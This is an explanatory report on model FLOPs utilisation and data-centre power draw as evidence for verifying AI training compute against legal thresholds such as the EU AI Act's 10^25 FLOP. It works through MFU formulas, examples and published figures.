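# Model FLOPs utilisation and power draw as evidence of what AI data centres compute

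## What a verifier of AI computing needs to know

An outsider could try to judge what an AI data centre has been computing from two measurements, model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) and power draw. MFU is the share of the machines' peak arithmetic that goes into an AI model. Power draw is the electricity the chips use as they work. Engineers watch both to keep costs down. AI governance researchers are interested in them because several laws now attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computing, and usually only the company that trained a model knows how much it used.

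The operator runs the data centre and decides what its chips do. The verifier is an outside party, such as a regulator or treaty inspectors, that checks what they are doing. The operator may not be the company whose model is on the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that AI developers often rent their computing, though some run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the largest cloud firms.

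### Operations, chips and clusters

At the hardware level, an AI model is arithmetic on a very large quantity of decimal numbers. One addition or multiplication of such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The EU's AI Act defines the term more broadly, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" (quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons). FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Many writers use "FLOPS" for both the total and the rate, which causes confusion because legal thresholds are set as totals while chip makers advertise rates.

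The chips that do this work are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many operations at once. NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, can do at most 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number formats common in training. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists published peaks for the same chip from 19.5 trillion for 32-bit numbers to 624 trillion for 8-bit integers, so a peak figure is of little use without the number format.

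A single A100 running at its 16-bit peak would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the AI Act. Developers therefore use clusters, in which a fast network connects thousands of chips to work on one job. Ten thousand A100s at peak would reach the threshold in 37 days. A real cluster would take longer because it never runs at its peak, and MFU measures how close it comes.

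### Training and inference

Training produces a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Inference is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a question, and does not change the weights.

Training proceeds in steps, each with the same phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of data and produces predictions, and the software measures their error. In the backward pass, the chips work back through the same calculation to find the gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the error. In a large cluster, different chips have usually processed different parts of the batch, so they must then exchange gradients over the network and combine them. Finally, in the weight update, the chips adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the next step begins.

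*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes the forward and backward passes of a training step as a high-power phase and the exchange of gradients as a low-power one, with the whole cycle taking about a second. The chips go through this cycle together because no step can finish until the slowest GPU does, so the cycle can still be visible in the power draw of a whole building.

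Inference also has phases, but they don't line up in the same way. The model first processes the user's prompt in a short burst of heavy arithmetic, then generates its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Serving software adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step. In the model of data-centre power that Kimpson and colleagues built for their detection study, this produces broad fluctuations with no regular period.

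Training and inference overlap. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, counts as training. So does reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, but much of the work is generating those attempts, which the chips run as inference.

### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. One watt is one joule per second. Energy is the total over a period, the integral of power over time:

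E = ∫ P(t) dt

A chip that draws a steady 500 watts for an hour uses 1.8 million joules, or half a kilowatt-hour. Power is the rate at which the chip uses energy, just as FLOP/s is the rate at which it performs FLOP.

Every operation uses some energy, so a verifier can use total energy to limit how much computing could have taken place, although the energy per operation varies a good deal. The shape of the power trace, the record of power over time, is better evidence of what kind of work it was. Over an hour, a chip that holds 300 watts uses the same energy as one that swings between 200 and 400 watts every half second. Only the second shows a cycle that might be training, and the hourly total alone would not distinguish the two.

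### Three questions that are easy to run together

A verifier may want to know how much computing a data centre did, what kind of computing it was, or whether the computing matches what the operator declared. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

The total number of operations a cluster carried out doesn't show a verifier what they were used for or what the operator reported. If a cluster carried out 10^25 operations in March and they all went into training one model, that model is at the EU threshold, but the threshold is irrelevant if the same operations went into answering customers' questions.

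A verifier who knows that a cluster did nothing but train still needs to know how much computing it did. A thousand A100s training for thirty days can do at most about 8 × 10^23 operations, far below any threshold now in law. Twenty thousand of them training for a year could do up to 2 × 10^26, which is above every such threshold. A detector that flags training would correctly flag both clusters, but the regulator could not tell from the flags which cluster could have crossed a threshold, or whether the operator had declared the run.

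A verifier can also find that a job matches its declaration while learning little else about it. An operator that wants to keep a job confidential might let the verifier record the job's power trace as a reference for later checks. If a trace from the following week looks the same, the verifier has some reason to believe the same job ran again. It still may not know how many operations the job involved, or whether the job was training.

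Research on verification tends to address one question at a time, and a good result on one question does not answer the others. For example, Kimpson, Baker and Graham say their study of A100 energy concerns how much computation ran, not what type it was. In their detection study, they look for training and do not try to count operations. Heim and colleagues also treat a workload's type and the compute it used as separate properties, and argue that cloud companies could estimate both from technical and billing data that they mostly already have.

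The third question can be divided further. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish checking that declared work is what the operator says it is from checking that there is no undeclared work. Undeclared work could take place in a data centre the verifier knows about or in one it doesn't. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) uses "correctness" to mean that known chips do what the operator declared, and "completeness" to mean that the verifier has accounted for every chip that could train a model. The study looks for unknown sites through a national grid's electricity use. MFU and on-site power readings help to check correctness, since the verifier must know where the chips are to use them.

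### The rules that raise these questions

Applying even a simple compute threshold means answering more than one of the questions. The threshold limits the amount of compute, but only training counts towards it, so whoever applies it must also know what kind of work was done. The laws now in force rely on developers to report, so whoever applies them must also decide whether to believe those reports.

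The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk, once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's text of *Article 51*, consolidated in July 2026, keeps that figure and directs the Commission to amend it when necessary as technology changes. The company that provides the model estimates the computation using methods in the Commission's guidelines. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. If the Commission becomes aware of a model that it was not notified about, it may designate that model as having systemic risk, but the article doesn't specify how the Commission would become aware.

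Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act by demanding information, requesting access to a model for evaluation and imposing fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. None of these powers measures what ran in a data centre. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports an open letter in which three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, argue that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use.

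California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It covers both integer and floating-point operations, which is sensible because chips like the A100 reach their highest rates on integers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), most of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and outside analysts estimated that only a few models were over the threshold at the time.

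Sources disagree about how far SB 53 lets anyone check companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a law that trusts companies to disclose their practices and gives government bodies the power to verify what they say. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. ARI's argument is stronger on training compute, because a power to check claims is of limited use without an independent measurement to check them against.

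New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier-AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only model developers. A company that just rents out the machines has no duties under either law, although it has the meters. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered such companies, but Newsom vetoed it. At the federal level, Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but only temporarily.

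California may go further. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that, as of mid-November 2026, state law did not require AI companies to undergo an audit. A new act, SB 813, creates a class of state-approved auditors whom companies may choose to use. On 18 November the governor's office published recommendations that would make independent testing and verification mandatory throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals, and the announcement does not mention measuring compute.

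International limits on training are at an even earlier stage. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty for a global compute cap in 2023. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, which cites their proposal, describes a milder scheme in which developers would notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and compute providers would check that notice before granting access. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that a model must be trained with fewer than a fixed number of operations. No such agreement is in force. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the EU was renewing its push for a global pact on AI through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

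A cap of this sort could leave inference free so that people could keep using existing models. The second question would then be the hardest to avoid, because a data centre could lawfully run at full load all year, and a high total of operations or energy would not show a violation. The verifier would have to tell one heavy workload from another. In the detection problem that Kimpson and colleagues pose, the operator declares inference, and the verifier has to decide from the power readings whether the main job is a training run instead.

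### Why a verifier might prefer a meter

A verifier's simplest source of information is the data centre's operator or the developer whose work it hosts. Heim and colleagues warn that companies' own reports may not always be reliable, because the incentives to obscure the results are growing. The UN board's brief says that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. Honest companies also gain from these checks, because without them their true reports are no more credible than a competitor's false ones.

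A GPU's own software provides cheap, detailed readings of its power, temperature and memory use, but the operator controls both the chip and the software. Kimpson and colleagues note in the energy study that relying on these readings would require tamper-resistant ways to read the chip, as well as monitoring firmware that can prove it is genuine, and that neither exists yet.

A sensor separate from the chip avoids that dependence. It could be as simple as a power meter clamped around an input cable, which a verifier could fit in an existing data centre. The sensor would still need protection from tampering. Baker and colleagues list six largely independent layers of verification: analogue sensors of this kind, security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They say that the sensor layer poses unsolved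 technical problems.

A power meter does not read the model's weights or training data, which is an attraction for companies and states with secrets to keep. This is also its main weakness, because it means the meter cannot show what is happening inside the computation, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes. The verifier has to infer that from the energy used and the shape of the power trace.

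To make this inference, a verifier needs to know what utilisation and power draw to expect from a data centre that reports its work honestly. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues outline, the verifier checks samples of the declared work on trusted machines, then checks whether all the declared work adds up to the amount of computing estimated from sensor readings. The second check requires knowing how efficiently a given cluster could have run a given job and how much power the job should have drawn. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) and the corresponding physical signature as an open research problem.

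## What model FLOPs utilisation measures

To calculate the MFU of a training run, an engineer needs to know how many tokens the cluster processes each second, how many operations the model's mathematics requires per token, and how many operations per second the chips could do at their peak:

MFU = (tokens per second × model FLOPs per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

The token rate comes from the training software, the operations per token from the model's design, and the peak from the chip's specification sheet. None of these measures what the chip's circuits did. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) therefore classes MFU as a software-defined metric, which an engineer can calculate in a simulator without a physical chip.

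Google researchers introduced the measure in their 2022 paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The measure lets engineers compare training runs that use different chips and software.

### Operations per token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which do most of their arithmetic by multiplying lists of numbers by matrices of weights. The chip multiplies each weight by one input number and adds the product to a running total. That is two operations per weight, so the forward pass of a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token.

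The backward pass takes about twice as many. *CWM* (2025), the technical report on an open coding model, explains why: the chips must find gradients for each layer's weights and also for its inputs. The weight gradients go into the weight update. The input gradients go back to the layer before, which needs them to work out its own. Each set takes another 2N operations, which gives the usual rule for training:

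2N (forward) + 4N (backward) = 6N operations per token

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used this rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* to estimate the compute behind their experiments. They left the embeddings out of N. Embeddings are tables that turn each token into a list of numbers, and looking up an entry takes almost no arithmetic.

The rule ignores part of the cost of attention, the operation by which a transformer relates each token to the others in its context. The comparisons between tokens involve no weights, so N doesn't capture them, and they become more expensive as the context gets longer. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives the PaLM paper's fuller formula:

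model FLOPs per token = 6N + 12LHQT

L is the number of layers, H the number of attention heads (sets of comparisons that run in parallel in each layer), Q the size of each head, and T the number of tokens in the sequence. H × Q equals the model's width, the number of values that represent each token.

Kaplan and colleagues put N at about 12 × L × width² for a standard transformer, so the attention term adds a fraction T ÷ (6 × width) to the basic count of 6N. For a model 8,192 values wide, that is 17% at a sequence length of 8,192 tokens and 267% at 131,072 tokens, where 6N leaves out most of the computation.

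Formulas also differ in how much of the attention computation they count. In most language models, a token attends only to earlier tokens, so half of the comparisons between tokens are unnecessary. The formula in *CWM* halves the attention term for that reason, while the PaLM formula counts it in full. For the same training run, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by the Chinese lab DeepSeek, reports utilisation of 43.7% with full attention and 38.9% with half.

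For a mixture-of-experts model, N should count only the active parameters, which are the ones a token passes through. Such a model contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so the rest require no arithmetic for that token. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, uses the active count in its MFU formula, or the total when the active count is unavailable. Using the total could produce an MFU above 100%, which is impossible. For example, Beam, a model that the AI company Reflection released in 2026, has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports an MFU of 21% in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Using the total parameter count would raise that figure to about 450%.

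Smaller mistakes are harder to notice. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts job on 288 GPUs at NVIDIA that had a reported MFU of 54%, one of the highest in the company's fleet. The training software calculated MFU as if the experts worked on lists of 2,048 numbers, but the model first compressed those lists to 512. The corrected MFU was 18%.

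### A worked example

Suppose a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) has 70 billion parameters and trains on 1,024 NVIDIA H100 chips at one million tokens per second. The published peak of an H100 is 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) in BF16, a common 16-bit format. Leaving out the attention term:

Model FLOPs per second: 6 × 70 × 10^9 × 10^6 = 4.2 × 10^17

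Peak of the cluster: 1,024 × 989 × 10^12 = 1.013 × 10^18

MFU = 4.2 × 10^17 ÷ 1.013 × 10^18 = 41.5%

The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, known as activations, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. If the engineers are short of memory, they can discard most of the activations and have the chips run the forward pass again during the backward pass. Rerunning the whole forward pass means the chips carry out 8N operations per token instead of 6N.

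Hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU) counts these repeated operations. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022), a paper from NVIDIA, defines model FLOPs as the operations required for one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the implementation or the hardware. Hardware FLOPs are the operations the chips actually perform. In the example, recomputation raises the hardware total to 5.6 × 10^17 operations per second and HFU to about 55%. MFU stays at 41.5% because the model still requires 6N operations per token.

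That calculation holds the speed fixed, but recomputation normally slows training down. In the NVIDIA paper's test of a 530-billion-parameter model on 280 A100s, a training step took 49.05 seconds with full recomputation and 37.83 seconds with the paper's method, which recomputes only a small part of each layer and also saves memory in other ways. The faster version had an MFU of 56.0% and an HFU of 57.0%. By the same arithmetic, the slower version had an MFU of about 43% and an HFU of about 58%. The chips did arithmetic at nearly the same rate in both, but training ran 23% more slowly with full recomputation.

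### Other figures called utilisation

Engineers and journalists use "utilisation" for at least two other quantities. Smolaks (2025) distinguishes them from MFU in *GPU utilization is a confusing metric*, an analysis for the data-centre advisory body Uptime Institute.

One measure is the share of time that servers are in use. Smolaks cites an estimate from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that GPU servers do useful work 75% to 85% of the time and otherwise idle at about 20% of their rated power. This share does not measure how much of their computing capacity the chips use while the servers are in use.

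The other is the "GPU utilisation" percentage that a chip reports through tools such as NVIDIA's nvidia-smi. It indicates whether the chip's processing units are executing anything, including moving data in and out of memory. A chip can therefore show 100% while doing no computation, as Smolaks points out. A cluster could be in use 80% of the time, show a GPU utilisation of 100% whenever it runs, and have an MFU of 41.5%.

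News coverage of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how easily readers can confuse MFU with the share of GPUs in use. In 2026 The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* reported that the company's MFU had been about 11% in recent weeks, according to a person who had seen the figure in an internal memo. Wccftech presented this as a share of the chips in its headline, *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*. Every one of those GPUs could run all day and the MFU could still be 11%. Wccftech also compared the figure with 43% for Meta's fleet and 46% for Google's. Those numbers match published results for single training runs, of Llama 3 in 2024 and PaLM in 2022, which don't describe either company's whole fleet.

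### Which peak to divide by

A chip's peak depends on the number format, so MFU does too. The H100's peak in the 8-bit format FP8 is 1,978 TFLOP/s, twice its BF16 peak. Measured against the FP8 peak, the same 70-billion-parameter run from the example has an MFU of 20.7%.

Chip makers also advertise a "sparse" peak, which applies only when half of the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern that lets the chip skip them. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) notes that NVIDIA quotes 360 × 10^15 operations per second for a rack of 72 GB200 chips in 16-bit formats, and that the rate for ordinary, dense matrices is half that. Ordinary training uses dense matrices, so dividing by the sparse peak also halves the MFU. Using the sparse FP8 figure from an H100's specification sheet would give the example run an MFU of about 10%.

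Many developers divide by the dense BF16 peak whatever format they train in. DeepSeek reported 43.7% for DeepSeek-V3 on this basis, although it trained the model largely in FP8. Against the FP8 peak, the figure would be about 22%. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* applies the BF16 peak to training in a 4-bit format and says that the result measures effective training speed rather than how busy the chip's 4-bit circuits are. A very efficient run could exceed 100% under this convention.

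Pedersen and colleagues propose a combined peak for runs that mix formats:

P_eff = (F₁ + F₂ + …) ÷ (F₁/P₁ + F₂/P₂ + …)

F₁ is the number of operations in one format and P₁ the chip's peak in that format. The formula divides the total work by the shortest time in which the chip could do it. If an H100 does half its operations in BF16 and half in FP8, its combined peak is 1,319 TFLOP/s. In one training run measured this way, on 6,144 GB200s, engineers sometimes switched from mixed formats to BF16 alone while they looked for faults. The chips' throughput stayed roughly constant after the switch, but the reported MFU rose because the peak was lower.

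A chip may be unable to reach even the correct peak. The H100's 989 TFLOP/s assumes a clock speed of 1,830 MHz. When Pedersen and colleagues ran a large BF16 matrix multiplication on one, the chip's power and temperature controls held the clock to an average of 1,352 MHz. At that speed, an H100 can do at most about 731 TFLOP/s, 74% of its published peak, however good the software is. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that its own training runs on H100s reached 56% of the published peak, or 70% of the highest rate that engineers have achieved in practice. Consumer chips can exceed their supposed peak. *LLMQ* (2025) measured one NVIDIA gaming card at up to 108%.

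To estimate the work done, a utilisation must be multiplied by the same peak that was used to calculate it. Davis (2025), in *AI's growth calls for useful IT efficiency metrics*, recommends that data-centre operators calculate the capacity of their AI servers from 32-bit figures. This is reasonable for tracking one site over time, but the A100's 32-bit peak is a sixteenth of its BF16 peak, so multiplying a 32-bit capacity by a BF16 MFU would understate the work sixteenfold.

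### Published values

In 2022, PaLM reached 46% model FLOPs utilisation on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which advises developers to aim for more than 40%. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported 38% to 43% for Meta's largest model at the time. Smolaks put well-optimised models at 35% to 45% in early 2025 and regarded anything over 50% as state of the art.

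Later disclosures vary more widely. NVIDIA's engineers publish some of the highest speeds. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 1,048 TFLOP/s per GB200 when training a model of DeepSeek-V3's design, or about 42% of the chip's dense BF16 peak. The benchmark was forced to split the work evenly among the model's experts. Reflection trained Beam on the newer GB300 and achieved half that utilisation.

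| Training run | Chips | MFU | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% | PaLM formula | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* |
| Llama 3 405B, 2024 | about 8,000 to 16,000 H100 | 38–43% | BF16 peak | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| DeepSeek-V3, reported 2025 | 2,048 H800 | 43.7% or 38.9% | BF16 peak; full or half attention | *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* |
| Deep Ignorance models, 2025 | 128 H100 | 56% | Dense BF16 peak | *Deep Ignorance* |
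| Beam pretraining, 2026 | 6,144 GB300 | 21% steady, 18% average | Dense BF16 peak; active parameters, no attention term | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| xAI, 2026 | about 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs | about 11% | Internal memo | The Information |

Developers mostly publish figures for large runs that they have spent months tuning, so the MFUs in the table are probably higher than is typical for the industry. Pedersen and colleagues found that ordinary training work on a group of NVIDIA's own clusters averaged about 20% MFU over two weeks, below the 35% to 50% that they consider healthy. That average covered only the roughly one-fifth of workloads that reported MFU. In a separate sample of 608 training jobs on H100s, the mean was 25%.

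xAI's 11% is low by any of these standards. A researcher at a rival firm told The Information that it was appallingly low and that most of xAI's competitors find it difficult to pass 40%. The figure is hard to compare more exactly without knowing which peak the memo used, since 11% of an FP8 peak would be 22% of a BF16 peak, about the same as Beam.

MFU is usually much lower in inference. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) measured an MFU of 0.096% for one audio model on a single H100 with simple software, and 9.95% for the same model and chip with software that handles many requests together.

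### What lowers MFU

Generating text or audio has a low MFU because the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory for every new token, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Handling many requests at once raises MFU because the chip can use each weight it fetches for all of them. Memory can limit training too, especially with small models that give a chip too little arithmetic for each number it fetches. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models, gives the MFU for training five sizes of model on the same four H100s. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, had an MFU of 12%. Those with between 560 million and 3.2 billion parameters reached 48% to 52%, and the 6-billion-parameter model had a lower MFU than those.

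Clusters also lose time to communication. When NVIDIA's engineers scaled their 530-billion-parameter model from 280 chips to 2,240, the extra exchange of gradients lengthened each step from 37.83 to 39.15 seconds, and MFU fell from 56.0% to 54.2%. The engineers thought that better overlap between communication and arithmetic could remove most of this small loss. But overlap can itself slow the arithmetic, because some chips use the same circuits for both. During DeepSeek-V3's training, up to 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each H800 handled network traffic.

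A software mistake can lower utilisation far more than the network does. Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics model on 256 H100s whose developers had left a debugging option switched on. The option made the servers' CPUs check every exchange between GPUs, so the GPUs spent most of each step waiting. Removing it raised utilisation 2.5-fold.

Pipeline idle time is another loss. A large model often doesn't fit on one chip, so developers divide its layers among groups of chips and pass small batches of data from one group to the next, like items on an assembly line. The last group has nothing to do until the first small batch reaches it, and the first group runs out of work before the others finish. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the ratio of idle time to working time as

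(PP − 1) ÷ (V × M)

where PP is the number of groups, M the number of small batches, and V the number of separate sections of the model that each group holds. With 16 groups, 32 small batches and one section each, the ratio is 47%. Splitting each group's share into four sections cuts it to 12%. DeepSeek-V3's training steps took just under 20 seconds, including about 2 seconds of pipeline idle time.

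Whether time lost to failures lowers the reported MFU depends on how the developer averages it. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, mostly from hardware faults, in 54 days of training Llama 3, but still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. It reported that percentage separately from MFU. Reflection also uses a separate measure, goodput, which is the share of a run's duration spent on steps that contributed to the final model. Goodput was 77% over the 21.9 days of Beam's pretraining.

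But the two losses overlap. Beam's pretraining recovered from 103 interruptions, with a median of 9.7 minutes before the first new step. MFU then took a median of 34 more minutes to return to 90% of its normal level. Reflection counted this slow recovery against MFU, not goodput, so MFU averaged 18% even though its steady value was 21%. At 18% of peak for 77% of the time, only about 14% of the computation the chips could have done at their peak in those three weeks went into the model.

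Some apparent losses of efficiency come from how operations are counted. Beam's MFU dropped to 13.7% when Reflection trained it on contexts of 32,000 tokens, and to 7.7% at 512,000. The company's formula omits the attention term, which made up only about 2% of the model's operations in pretraining but grows as documents get longer. At 512,000 tokens, the chips were probably doing a good deal of necessary arithmetic that the MFU figure leaves out. Reflection warns in its report against reading the differences between its figures as differences in efficiency.

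### Model FLOPs and the power meter

Developers count model FLOPs to measure how fast training is progressing, so they leave out repeated operations, which don't advance it. Power draw includes everything the chips do, because recomputing a forward pass takes electricity just as computing it the first time does.

In the 70-billion-parameter example, the chips carry out 5.6 × 10^17 operations per second when they recompute the forward pass. Even if a verifier could infer that rate perfectly from power draw, the rate would fit both a run that processes one million tokens per second with full recomputation and a run that processes 1.33 million with none. The second run performs a third more model FLOPs per second, and the verifier would need to know how the operator had configured the training software to tell which run had taken place.

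Recomputation is the largest routine cause of the gap between the two counts, but there are others. Chips multiply matrices in fixed-size tiles and fill any unused space with zeros, which they multiply like other numbers. Pedersen and colleagues found that this increases the number of operations by 2% to 3% on average for large, well-aligned matrices, and can increase it by more than 50% for very small ones. When a failure sends a run back to its last saved state, the chips repeat steps they have already done. The convention of counting attention in full has the opposite effect. Modern software skips the unnecessary half, so MFU includes operations that the chips did not perform.

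Even people who work on MFU and HFU confuse them. Pedersen and colleagues describe an 8-billion-parameter video model whose training software reported an MFU of 26%, while the chips' own counters showed 34%. The software had left out a recomputed forward pass, and adding it raised the figure to 33%. Pedersen and colleagues treat this as correcting an error, but by the definitions in NVIDIA's 2022 paper, 26% was the correct MFU and 33% was the HFU.

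The counters in that study measure something closer to what a power meter responds to. They record the fraction of clock cycles in which the chip's tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, are active. Pedersen and colleagues multiply this fraction by the ratio of the actual clock speed to the maximum to get what they call overall FLOP utilisation, which includes recomputation and padding and requires no knowledge of the model. Across the 608 H100 jobs, its correlation with reported MFU was only 0.53. It rose to 0.78 when they excluded 82 jobs for which the training software had miscounted the model's operations. However, the operator controls these counters, as it does the chip's other readings of itself.

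Chips also use power for work that neither MFU nor HFU counts, such as moving data between memory and processor, though this takes much less energy than heavy arithmetic. Smolaks describes the link between MFU and power as more or less direct but not perfectly linear. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* explains that the link weakens when a job is waiting on memory, because MFU can fall sharply while the chip remains busy. A verifier who starts from a power reading therefore has to estimate how much of the energy went into arithmetic, and then how much of that arithmetic the model required.

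## Estimating utilisation and training compute from outside

An outsider who knows which chips an operator used, and for how long, can estimate training compute without a power reading. Rearranging the definition of MFU gives an accounting identity:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × time × MFU

The first three factors multiply to the cluster's capacity, the most operations it could have done in that time.

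Suppose 16,384 H100s train a model for 90 days. Their capacity in BF16 is

16,384 × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 7.776 × 10^6 seconds = 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP

At an MFU of 40%, the run would use 5.0 × 10^25 operations, which is five times the AI Act's threshold and half of California's. An outsider who doesn't know the MFU can still work out how high it would have to be for the run to pass each threshold:

| Number format | Capacity of the cluster | MFU needed to pass 10^25 | MFU needed to pass 10^26 |
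|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1.26 × 10^26 | 8% | 79% |
| FP8 | 2.52 × 10^26 | 4% | 40% |

The run almost certainly passed the EU threshold, since even the 11% utilisation reported for xAI would be enough. Whether it could have passed 10^26 depends on the number format. Every chip would have to sustain 785 TFLOP/s, and at the clock speed Pedersen and colleagues measured, an H100 can reach at most about 731 in BF16. In FP8, 785 TFLOP/s is 40% of the peak, which is nearly twice what DeepSeek-V3 reached against its FP8 peak but still arithmetically possible. The outsider would have to establish that the run used BF16 before concluding that it stayed below 10^26.

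### What an outsider can learn about each factor

An inspector on site could count the chips. A cloud company knows the number from its billing records, which Heim and colleagues consider highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. Outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research organisation estimates a site's AI computing capacity from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its *Google Omaha* profile, updated in September 2026, estimates that one site in Nebraska has the equivalent of 199,000 H100s. According to TechSpot, Epoch's estimates from cooling equipment can vary by as much as a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. The Omaha figure also covers the whole site, and doesn't show how many chips worked on any one job.

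An outsider who knows the chip model can find its peak on the specification sheet, but that peak can vary by a factor of two or more with the number format. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) advise using the peak of the smallest format when chips run several jobs in different formats at once. This may overestimate compute but shouldn't underestimate it. In an international agreement, the verifier might not trust the chip maker's figures. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chips with known ones, or removing their layers and scanning the circuits.

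Training time is easier to bound. Erben and colleagues estimate that leading training runs last two to four months and think a run is unlikely ever to exceed a year. For chips in a declared data centre, Baker and colleagues would count active hours with electricity meters on the unit that distributes power to each server. An outsider must then use an MFU averaged over the same hours. Reflection's Beam lost time to failures and slow recoveries, so applying its steady MFU of 21% to the whole run would overstate the compute by about half.

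MFU is usually the hardest factor to learn. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language-model training, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30% to 50% for large distributed runs. Both ranges probably reflect the runs that developers chose to describe. Epoch AI's study of growth in training compute had utilisation estimates for only 22 models, which suggested that utilisation rose slightly, by a factor of about 1.1 a year. NVIDIA's ordinary training jobs averaged 20% to 25%, at the low end of the first range and below the second. An outsider who assumed 40% for a cluster that ran at 11% would overstate its compute by a factor of 3.6.

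### Hardware-based estimates in research and law

Epoch AI uses the identity to estimate the compute behind models whose developers don't report it. For example, OpenAI reported that it trained iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 V100-days (one NVIDIA V100 chip running for one day, 2,500 times over). Epoch AI assumed that the training used 16-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is 125 TFLOP/s, and that utilisation was 30%:

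2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Epoch grades its estimates by how much it had to assume. If utilisation is the only unknown, Epoch is 90% confident that the true value is within a factor of three of its estimate. The factor rises to ten when more information is missing. MedBERT's developers didn't report the number format the medical language model used or whether they used the chip's tensor cores, and these details could change the estimate fourfold. GPT-4 is in the least certain grade, with a factor of 31, because Epoch had only second-hand reports of its hardware and training time.

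Estimates like these are the main public evidence of which models have crossed the legal thresholds. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model whose training compute Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch extrapolated that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

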